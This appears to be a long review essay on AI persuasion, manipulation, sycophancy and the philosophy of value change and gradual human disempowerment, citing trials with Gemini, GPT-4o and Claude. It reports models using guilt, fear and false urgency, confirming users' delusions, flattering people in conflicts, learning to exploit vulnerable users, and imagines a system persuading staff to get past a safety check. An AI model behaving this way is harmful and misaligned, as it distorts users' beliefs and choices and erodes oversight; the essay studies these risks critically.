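An AI system can persuade someone with good arguments, so a trial that records only changed opinions doesn't measure manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured separately how often a model tried manipulative tactics and how often people changed their minds. Its 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting an option. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive anyone or make up information in the other.

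The researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The lower figure fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that chatbots may exploit customers when given only a goal.

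However, more manipulation did not reliably produce more change. On policy questions, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but Gemini did no better with the manipulative instructions than without them. In the investment task, the instructions increased Gemini's influence on only one of the four outcomes. In the supplement task, people were more likely to switch sides when Gemini had the instructions. Without them, Gemini was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference that people already had. Participants found Gemini repetitive about supplements, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health.

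Some tactics may have backfired. People whose conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move towards Gemini's view, while those whose conversations maligned another group were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Appeals to guilt may put people off, but Gemini may also have used them when someone was already resisting its view.

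The results suggest that counting manipulative phrases is a bad way to predict how much a system will influence people, but they don't show that manipulation is harmless. Akbulut and her co-authors consider trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrong in itself, even if the attempt fails. The trial also had to avoid seriously harming participants, so it couldn't test manipulation where it may work best, on lonely or desperate people over a long time.

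### What happens in ordinary conversations?

In all of these trials, somebody had told the AI to persuade. People who use a chatbot at home usually want help with something, and nobody has told it to argue for a particular side. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of use in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and used a method that let them study patterns without reading anyone's conversations.

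The researchers were looking for situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that she believes false things about reality, makes value judgments that are not her own, or acts against her values. Suppose she has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might wrongly convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might leave her with the right facts but pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that jobs matter more than wildlife. Or she might keep both her facts and her values but, because she is short of time, submit an AI-written public comment that doesn't reflect her views. Losing a skill doesn't count unless she needs it to understand reality or live by her values. For example, someone who has satellite navigation isn't disempowered by losing the ability to steer by the stars.

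A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values. So Sharma and his co-authors mostly measured potential, meaning that a conversation gave disempowerment an opening. They compare this to a patient's position with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and most of what the patient knows about his illness, which creates potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on how the doctor behaves. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion:

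- *Reality distortion* is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- *Value judgment distortion* is severe if the user systematically hands over moral judgments to the AI.
- *Action distortion* is severe if the user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life.

Severe potential was rare, with a rate of 0.076% for reality distortion, about one conversation in 1,300, and lower rates for the other two. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%.

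In the cases of reality distortion, Claude usually agreed with a belief the user already held and seldom introduced a falsehood itself. Some users thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence. Most of these conversations escalated, with users returning to make larger claims. Other users asked for moral verdicts, typically on a partner, and Claude called the partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave. Others asked what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude told them what to say, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending the message, and they came back for help with later messages.

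The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, often acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief. In 0.018%, there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it. They wrote "It wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. (These phrases come from Claude's privacy-protecting summaries, so they may not be the users' exact words.) Their complaint is close to that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, though they had followed a script rather than a craving. The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret a message don't go back to tell the chatbot.

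In a separate collection of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held for each of the three kinds of distortion. The same was true of conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average only where users appeared to have acted against their values or judgments, often with regret. Earlier work by Williams and his co-authors had shown that a model can learn to exploit users if their ratings reward it, but it used simulated users. The ratings here were of roughly that kind and came from real people, although each applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

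Sharma and his co-authors checked whether Anthropic's own training would pass this on. Companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, and use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers had such a model choose among as many as 32 answers to prompts designed to tempt Claude into bad advice. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

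In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models released shortly before then may explain the rise. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models got better at routine work, fewer people may have complained about failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

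The study has other weaknesses. It covers one company's product, and it follows conversations rather than people, so it can't show what users did afterward. Claude models did the grading, and their grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale. The most serious weakness may be the lack of a human comparison. People have long asked friends whether they were in the wrong and what to text back, and by these definitions a bossy friend or an advice columnist would score badly too. The 8% partly measures how much people want to be told what to do. A survey of conversations can't establish cause, so it can't show whether Claude makes this worse.

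### An experiment with flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery was. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so today's may do better or worse.

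The researchers then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. For half of them, they instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. After eight rounds of conversation, that half rated their own conduct about one point more right on a seven-point scale than the other half did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their ways. In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply from an AI. The gaps were wider, at two points and one and a half points, perhaps because people change their minds more easily about an imaginary quarrel.

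The other half of the participants in the live experiment talked to a model instructed to treat their behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, rather than to a neutral adviser. The one-point gap therefore combines the effects of flattery and scolding, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Nobody had established who was in the wrong in these conflicts either, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been right to. The experiment does show that a few minutes with a chatbot can noticeably change how people judge their own conduct, and that the direction of the change depends on an instruction they never see.

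People rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and said they would be more likely to use it again. They didn't seem to recognise the flattery, since they called this version objective or fair about as often as other participants said the same of the critical one. Someone who asks a friend for reassurance usually knows what she is getting, but someone who thinks she has consulted an impartial judge and is told she did nothing wrong may be worse off than if she had asked nobody.

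The evidence on dependence is weaker. Cheng and her co-authors use the word "dependence" in their title, but they measured only whether people said they would use the AI again. Sharma and his co-authors found users who consulted Claude before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first, and who worried about running out of messages. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Those people may have turned to Claude because they had nobody else, so these conversations don't show that Claude made them dependent. Testing that would take a much longer experiment that followed the same people for months.

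### Could a superintelligence talk anyone into anything?

In 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, in a post that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. If "superhuman" means better than the best people, he was right about typed conversations with strangers. People who fear superintelligence often mean that it could convince anyone of anything, so that no guard, voter or regulator could safely talk to it. That would take far more persuasive power than a 13-point shift demonstrates.

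There is some evidence that AI systems will keep getting more persuasive. In the 2025 trials, larger models were more persuasive, and so were models trained to persuade. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training could move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. Their methods were fairly simple, and a company or government that tried harder could surely do better.

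But the measured growth is slow. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, a model trained with a million times more would gain less than 10 points. Even that is uncertain, because the relation between size and persuasion was not reliable among the commercial models. The most persuasive of those in early 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, while the AI systems in the later trials, several of them much more capable, averaged about 13. This comparison is rough because the two sets of trials used different issues and participants, but it shows no improvement close to the leap in mathematics or programming.

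The reason may be that the limit is now how much a person can read. The AI beat the debaters by writing more, and it already wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. At an ordinary reading speed, those words take up eight of the conversation's 14 minutes. When the AI went from 12 claims to 37, it gained about four points. If the same pattern held, it would need more than 110 claims to gain another four, and few people would read them all. Even a superintelligence that could think a million times faster than a person would be limited by that person's reading speed. To do much better, it would have to make each sentence more persuasive, and the present systems were no better at that than the coached debaters.

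People can also stop listening. Participants in these trials were paid, and hardly anyone spends a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot otherwise. Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that how many people a message reaches has usually mattered more than how persuasive it is, and that settled opinions and short attention spans have always made it hard to change minds on a large scale. They also cite theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. Their own trials don't test those limits, because many people have no firm view on the policy questions they used. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can talk a devout person out of her religion or a mother into abandoning her child. Labelling messages as AI-written looks like a weak defence, though, since it has not made them less persuasive in the research so far.

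The main weakness of this evidence of limits is that it all comes from short conversations between strangers. Religious sects have changed people's whole lives through months of daily contact, even if most of those they approach never join, and an AI companion can also talk to someone every day for months. The personalisation that did so little in the trials used a few facts about each person, whereas Ruth's companion knew what she had confided over two years. People can also give an AI more attention than the political trials suggest. Some users in Sharma's study came to Claude for advice about the people they loved and exchanged more than a hundred messages with it in a single conversation. Researchers have yet to test whether influence builds up over many such conversations or fades after each one, as it did in the trials.

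A superintelligence might also find methods of influence that no person or present-day AI has thought of. No experiment on current systems can rule this out, but the possibility alone isn't much evidence that such methods exist. Greater intelligence doesn't always help a persuader when the other person isn't listening or doesn't want to cooperate.

So the claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything has little support at present. But it would rarely need to. The system that runs the reservoir has to persuade only a majority of the residents, and it can begin with those who already half agree. A system trying to get past a safety check has to persuade only whoever is on duty, and it may be able to choose when to try. A model like the one Williams and his co-authors trained has to influence only the few users who are most vulnerable. We can learn little about those users from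 average effects of 10 or 13 points. We can also learn little from them about a world in which one company's assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people every week and the company decides which positions the assistant will argue for.

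## When is a change in a person's values still their own?

People's values change throughout their lives, often for the better. When Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to look for distorted value judgments, they told it that people naturally refine their values through reflection and dialogue. The simplest way to separate such growth from distortion is to count new values as a person's own unless someone manipulated the person into holding them, but whether this works depends on what manipulation is.

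### An adviser that tells only the truth

Suppose Ruth, in her thirties, asks a superintelligent adviser whether to stay in her church. The adviser never says anything false, but it knows far more about the church than she could take in, so it has to choose what to tell her, and it can foresee how each choice would affect her. If it begins with how the bishops handled complaints of abuse, she will leave within the year, whereas she will stay for life if it begins with the women who sat up with her dying mother. She will be equally glad of her decision in either case.

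Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and that person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. By this definition the adviser probably does manipulate Ruth. She hears the facts it tells her, but she doesn't know why it put one of them first or what she would have concluded from others.

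The adviser could tell Ruth openly that it will start with the bishops because that will make her leave. Susser and his co-authors think that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. This is reasonable for a car salesman's influence. But the adviser can also predict how Ruth will react to the announcement and choose facts that will work on her even after she has heard it, so she regains very little control.

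People also manipulate each other openly, as Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. In another, a marketing expert nearing thirty knows why she is seeing advertisements for baby products, but still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a scheme would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it, so whether the schemer had manipulated anyone would depend on how alert the victim was.

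Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason, as hypnosis does in films. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that this sets the bar too high, because nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though the victim still thinks about what to do. Defenders can say instead that manipulation bypasses *or subverts* reason, but Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, rejects that too. He imagines Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that life would be pointless if God didn't exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them calmly, accepts them and kills himself, as James intended. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another with nothing but good arguments. One could reply that James was wicked but not manipulative.

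It matters whether Ruth's adviser influences her by ordering the facts or by selecting them. Suppose her decision depends on whether the church does more good than harm, and 20 independent facts bear on this. Ten of them each double the odds that it does more good, and the other ten each halve them. A perfect reasoner who started at even odds and heard all 20 would end at even odds whatever the order, because the doublings and halvings cancel out. So if the order changes Ruth's mind about this, something other than good reasoning must be at work, and the influence can count as manipulation on the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. But if she starts at even odds and hears only the ten favourable facts, the odds rise to $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to one, without any mistake in her reasoning about them. To correct for this, she would have to know how the adviser chose them. The bypassing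 view therefore doesn't cover selection, although selection is the more powerful of the two methods.

Klenk's own account handles selection better. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that someone acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method shows her the reasons she has for it. Klenk calls this indifference. He dropped his earlier term, carelessness, because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. In an example he takes from Gorin, a politician uses rational arguments only because they are the best way to win votes. Klenk thinks she still manipulates her voters. His account doesn't require bad intentions, so it also covers a recommender system that is built to keep people watching and selects videos without regard to whether they have reason to watch them.

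Two advisers could therefore tell Ruth the same facts in the same order, and only one of them would be manipulating her. The first chose those facts because they matter most to a decision like hers, and the second because its owner wants her out of the church. This seems right, and it explains what is wrong with James. But Ruth could not tell from what they wrote which one was manipulating her. The account also implies that many loving parents are manipulators, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

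But even if an adviser sincerely wants to show Ruth her reasons for staying in her religion and for leaving it, whichever it presents first will decide whether she stays. The adviser might say that it has to start somewhere, which is much like how people defend nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who may not use this as an excuse to push a rival for a job out of the door. The man can at least bump people by accident, whereas the adviser knows where every opening leads. If it picked one at random, it would knowingly be letting chance decide Ruth's religion. On Klenk's account nobody has manipulated her, but it is still unclear whether the belief or disbelief she ends up with is her own.

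### Changes that people can steer

Nora Ammann judges a change in values by its process, not by the motives of whoever influenced it. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate if the person can't determine it and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so. This test can distinguish two cases that looked identical when we described people's tastes only with numbers. The girl who learned to love string quartets knew what the lessons were for and could have quit. The reader whose app turned him from essays to clips didn't know it was changing his taste, and the app stopped showing him the essays that might have reminded him of what he used to like.

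The girl is also an example of what Agnes Callard calls aspiration in her book *Aspiration* (2018). People often work to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand, as when someone takes a music class hoping to come to love music. An AI system that talked her out of this because she currently preferred the radio would harm her. Ammann's value change problem is how to build AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

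Some critics reply that a person's final values should never change, only her beliefs about how to serve them. On their view, a man who loses his contempt for foreigners after meeting some has corrected a factual mistake, and he always valued the happiness of anyone he recognised as fully human. This explains a good deal of moral progress. But the girl didn't discover that quartets served something she already wanted, unless we credit her with a very general value such as enjoying herself, and that value would also justify turning the reader to clips.

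People can't correct a change they don't notice. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, think that conversations with AI can change people's values without their noticing, and that this can alienate them from who they are. They are especially concerned about people outside the West, because language models tend to reflect American values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift towards "personal focus" after people interact with language models. This gives the worry some support, though a temporary shift doesn't show that people have lost a value.

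The philosopher Aboodi objected in 2025 that such shifts are a problem only when manipulation causes them, and that the concern with authenticity is peculiar to rich Western societies. The truthful adviser counts against his first point, since it could change Ruth's faith without manipulating her. But a change isn't bad just because nobody noticed it. Many people grow more patient in their forties without noticing, and the people in *Deflecting the Value Compass* apparently drifted back. By Ammann's standard, what matters is whether they could have noticed and resisted. Against his second point, a grandmother in Lagos can object to what a foreign chatbot is teaching her grandchildren about respect for their elders without having a theory of authenticity.

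How much control people lose is partly a question for experiments. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and his co-authors, argues that nobody can show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy without testing the claim. Neither a definition of manipulation nor Ammann's definition of legitimacy can settle whether it does.

### When good change is prevented

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for one way people stop developing their values. People's values guide what they notice. If they replace a rich, vague value with a precise measure, they pay more attention to whatever the measure counts and less to everything else. They then miss the experiences that could have shown them what the measure left out.

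Suppose a man walks in the hills because he likes the birds, the views and talking to his brother. He buys a watch that counts his steps and starts choosing routes that raise the count. A year later he is walking alone beside a main road. He could still decide that steps aren't what he cares about, but he now has less contact with the birds, the views and the conversation that might prompt him to.

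Ammann thinks advanced AI would make this worse. A person who reads job applications sometimes comes across an unusual candidate and realises that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI system that applies the firm's criteria more exactly will reject that candidate, and the firm won't learn of its mistake. This is a good argument against giving a system a fixed list of criteria. It is weaker against a superintelligence, which could understand that the criteria are incomplete and show the firm some candidates who don't fit them. Metrics can also lose their influence over time, as many people get bored with their step counters.

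Lock-in would be a more lasting form of the same harm. If Europeans in 1700 had built machines that served their values permanently, the machines might well have protected the slave trade. People today have no special reason to think they are the first generation without serious moral mistakes.

Qiu, He and colleagues argue in "The Lock-in Hypothesis" (2025) that lock-in could happen without anyone deciding on it. Language models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and later models learn from those people. Suppose, for example, that the residents of a town hold views on a question that average 40 on a scale of 100. Their assistant always gives the average view, and each year everyone moves a fifth of the way towards it. The gap between any two residents shrinks by a fifth a year, so after ten years only about 11% of it is left. The average stays at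 40 even if 70 would have been wiser, and hardly anyone is left near 70 to argue for it.

Qiu and his co-authors simulated a feedback loop of this kind with language models and also studied records of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of those conversations fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. Their hypothesis predicts this, but a new version may also attract different users or lead the same users to ask for different things. Conversations can also become less varied without people's values becoming fixed. The study makes lock-in more plausible but does not show that it has begun.

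### Does it help if people approve afterwards?

A superintelligence could ask people whether they are happy with how they have changed. But the hypnotist in Frankfurt's case could implant approval along with a craving, and even approval that nobody implanted can be poor evidence that a change is the person's own.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. People stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they aren't aware of, because this spares them frustration. He contrasts these preferences with those that people form by deliberately training themselves to want less, or by learning from experience. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village may prefer the village and still prefer it when she is free to move, while the fox would probably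 want the grapes again if he could reach them.

Suppose Ruth lives in the world where AI-run firms have taken over the economy and nothing her water board decides matters beyond the valley. After ten years she says that politics never suited her anyway. We could test whether this preference is adaptive by giving the board its influence back and seeing whether she changes her mind. But nobody can run that test if people have lost their influence for good. They would then say in a survey that they were content, whether or not they would still want that influence if they could have it. Their contentment would still be worth something, just as someone who has made peace with losing a leg is better off than someone who hasn't.

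L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which remains even when people have every option open to them. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it love their new lives and say she can't understand until she tries, but they are judging by vampires' tastes. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a first child, are like this. People can't know beforehand what the experience will be like for them, and afterwards they judge it by values it may have given them.

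She suggests that they can choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become. That seems sensible for a couple thinking about having a child. It is less reassuring if an AI system has designed the experience, because the system could design one that nearly everyone would be glad of afterwards, whatever it did to them. Predicting that they would be glad wouldn't help either, since the person deciding whether to become a vampire could already tell from her friends that she would probably be glad.

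A person's approval of a change in their values is evidence that the change was their own only to the extent that they might not have approved. If some people who go through the change regret it, and those who don't can still explain what they used to care about, then their approval is some evidence.

### What people would want if they knew more

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, suggested that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wished to be, and had developed further together. Under his proposal, it should act where those wishes would agree. This standard doesn't rely on people's present or later approval.

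In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his decision but leave him without the diamond, so a helper who knows where the diamond is should give him box B. Yudkowsky saw that many cases would be harder. He called the uncertainty about what a person would come to want "spread", and thought a system should be wary of acting where it was large.

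Ruth's case might have a large spread. An idealised Ruth could take in every fact about the church, so the adviser could no longer mislead her by leaving some out. The order in which she learned the facts could still matter. Hearing about her mother's last nights first might make her care more about loyalty and so give less weight to the bishops. The earlier calculation showed that order makes no difference to a perfect reasoner's odds, but it didn't show that there is only one right way for Ruth's values to develop.

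Philosophers were already arguing about similar accounts of what is good for a person. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), asks how anyone could become fully informed about the lives open to her. She could properly know some of them only by living them. If she lived them one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next. For example, she couldn't learn what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, knowing nothing else, while remembering a career in a big city. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have to recover all the memories at the end and compare them, and it isn't clear that she could properly appreciate every life from any single point of view.

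In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati doubts that such a person's wishes would have authority over the original person. Someone who had absorbed all that information might have a very different character, and Ruth could reasonably ask why she should follow that person's wishes. Peter Railton had suggested asking what the informed self would want her uninformed self to want. The informed Ruth might be bored by cellos but still want the real Ruth to go on building them. Sobel answers that the informed Ruth might see her old, limited self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real Ruth would be better off dead.

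These objections are strongest against the full ideal. A more modest version, which corrects a factual mistake and gives people a quiet week to think, avoids most of them and is enough to find the diamond. But it wouldn't remove deeply rooted errors, and even the full version might not remove them all. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that fanatical ideologies forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil, so they could survive a very long reflection. A fanatic who was made more like the person he wishes to be might only become more fanatical.

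### Serving wants that the system can change

An AI system that serves human wants has to find out what they are. If it also teaches children, recommends friends and answers most questions, it will help shape those wants. Ammann uses performative power, Hardt and colleagues' measure of a firm's ability to change the people who use its systems. The more performative power a firm has, the more easily it can improve its predictions by changing people, as Russell feared.

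The researcher who commented on Ammann's essay points out that even an entirely benevolent firm would have to specify which changes in people's values are legitimate. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* similarly criticizes safety research for concentrating on representing human values accurately and ignoring how they change. A system could represent people's values perfectly every day while gradually changing them.

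Suppose a system serves each generation's values faithfully and influences the next generation only in ways the present one approves of. If each generation keeps 95% of the values it inherits, only about 8% of the original values will remain after 50 generations. Every generation may have approved of the changes it saw, even though the first would have been horrified by the result. That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, since our values also differ greatly from those of people 50 generations ago, and most of us don't want theirs back. But many rival influences produced our values, whereas here the same system would both shape people's values and report what they now want.

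Designers could try to escape this circle by asking what people would have wanted without the system, as Carroll and his co-authors' natural-shifts standard does for a single user and app. For a whole society, the question soon stops making sense. Once AI has taught several generations and introduced many couples who went on to have children, some people would not have existed without it. Designers could instead rely on the values people held before the system was built, but those might include the mistakes of their time. If the system idealised those values, it would have to choose among the different ways people could develop, which is the same problem the truthful adviser faces.

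They might prefer to give the system good values of its own and trust it to protect people's ability to develop theirs. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen doubt that the system would keep those values. As Blackman summarises their argument in *Existentialist Risk*, an artificial general intelligence would have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it. People have this freedom too, and a soldier's son can become a pacifist. However, being able to reject a value doesn't give anyone a motive to do so. Most parents, for example, never seriously consider ceasing to love their children. But if Tubert and Tiehen are right, a superintelligence that fixed people's values for their own good would be denying them a freedom it had itself.

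Parents also shape the wants that they then try to satisfy, and few people conclude that those parents' grown-up children have no values of their own. But parents can't foresee what each bedtime story will do. They compete with teachers, friends and books, and their children eventually leave home. A superintelligence that advised everyone would foresee far more and might have no competitors, and people might be unable to get away from its advice.

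## Could humanity lose its influence without an AI takeover?

An AI system doesn't have to seize power for people to lose theirs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how companies, governments and private individuals could replace people with AI one task at a time, because the AI is cheaper or better. Each replacement would make sense to whoever made it, and no system would have to plot against anyone. People could still end up with no say over the future and no way to regain it. The argument consists of six claims:

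1. The economy, culture and the state give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these institutions in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions can't function without human work and thought.
3. The less the institutions depend on people, the weaker both kinds of influence become, and the further the results can drift from what people want.
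4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The institutions affect one another. A company can use its economic power to change laws and public opinion, for example, and so gain more economic power.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

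People mostly disagree about whether institutions have served people because they needed people, and would stop if they no longer did. Hardly anyone denies that some industries profit from harming people, or that money buys political influence.

### Why institutions have served people

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. These figures overlap because people spend their wages. So most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. A woman can buy a coffee on her way to work because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, even if none of them cares about her, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI did all the work, the café would have no reason to serve her unless she got money some other way.

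Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and his co-authors think AI could eventually do both kinds of work, which would leave people little to move on to. This is a forecast, because present systems still fail at too many things for that.

Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, a limit on the dictator's power that automated police would remove.

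The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other natural wealth instead of taxing its people's work. *Position* (2026) warns that governments living on AI revenue would similarly lose their incentive to look after citizens, and urges them to tax AI use before that happens. Norway complicates the comparison, because it has had oil money for half a century and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes wages. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives, which is also a reason to act early.

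Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or even get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. If people's incomes grew by 2% a year while the whole economy grew by 10%, after 30 years they would be about 80% richer, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about a tenth of what it had been. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. This could happen if AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If a family spent a fifth of its income on housing, and its income grew by 2% a year while its housing costs grew by 7%, housing would take up its entire income after about 34 years.

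A government that still answered to its voters could prevent this quite easily by reserving land for housing. So the bleakest economic predictions depend on people losing their political influence as well.

### What culture would become without people

Kulveit and his co-authors define culture broadly, to include beliefs, customs and values as well as songs and films, and they treat it as something that evolves. Ideas compete, and the ones that people repeat survive. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now all of them have needed people to carry them, so an idea that destroyed everyone who held it could not last. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 19th century and have almost none today. Harmful customs can still survive for a long time, as foot-binding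 did in China for centuries. But if AI systems wrote an idea's sermons, made its films and recommended them to each new generation, the idea might last even if it destroyed everyone who held it.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) distinguishes three roles that AI could take over from people: making culture, selecting what spreads, and talking with people as they work out what they think.

AI systems can already make stories cheaply and fit them to one listener. A father can ask for a bedtime story in which his own daughter tames the dragon, which no publisher can offer him. The daughter may love it, but her classmates will never have heard it, so they can't argue with her about whether the hero was right, as they could about a story they all knew. Human authors might survive in niche markets, a position Kulveit and his co-authors compare to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose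 artists in some ways have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but which are marginal in the countries around them.

Selection can change values without anyone being persuaded. Suppose half the stories in circulation praise loyalty to one's family and half praise striking out on one's own. If recommendation systems favour the second kind enough to raise its ratio to the first by 10% a year, after 25 years there will be about 11 stories of the second kind for every one of the first. This could happen without anyone intending it, since stories about striking out might be more common in the text that companies used to train those systems. But people get bored and look for something different, so a bias like this would probably not continue unchecked.

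Machines can easily reproduce some ideas, and an early example is Sydney, a moody, defensive and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sahoo considers this a small case of machines passing on culture among themselves, but people did at least as much to spread Sydney, because they found it fascinating.

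Companionship may matter more than stories, because people learn many of their values from those they love. AI companions offer unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from anyone else. Kulveit and his co-authors note that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma attached to intimate relationships with AI, which would be a change in values that began with the companions. Children might be affected most. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots designed for touch and warmth, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Those robots could not speak. A talking robot could also tell a child what is fair or shameful, and the company that sold it would decide how it behaved.

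AI could also speed up the invention of ideas. Societies took decades to learn to be wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. If AI systems could produce and test thousands of conspiracy theories or moral crusades, people would have less time to learn which ones to distrust. The persuasion trials are mildly reassuring, since most of the effect of one conversation faded within months. But people absorb a culture over many years, and no trial has lasted that long.

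Any of this can begin while people are still part of the process. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper columnist lets an AI assistant draft her columns, and the drafts depart slightly from what she believes. If she can write four columns in the time a rival needs for one, editors may prefer her, and readers will get more of the assistant's opinions under her name. Situational disempowerment like hers could change a whole culture in this way.

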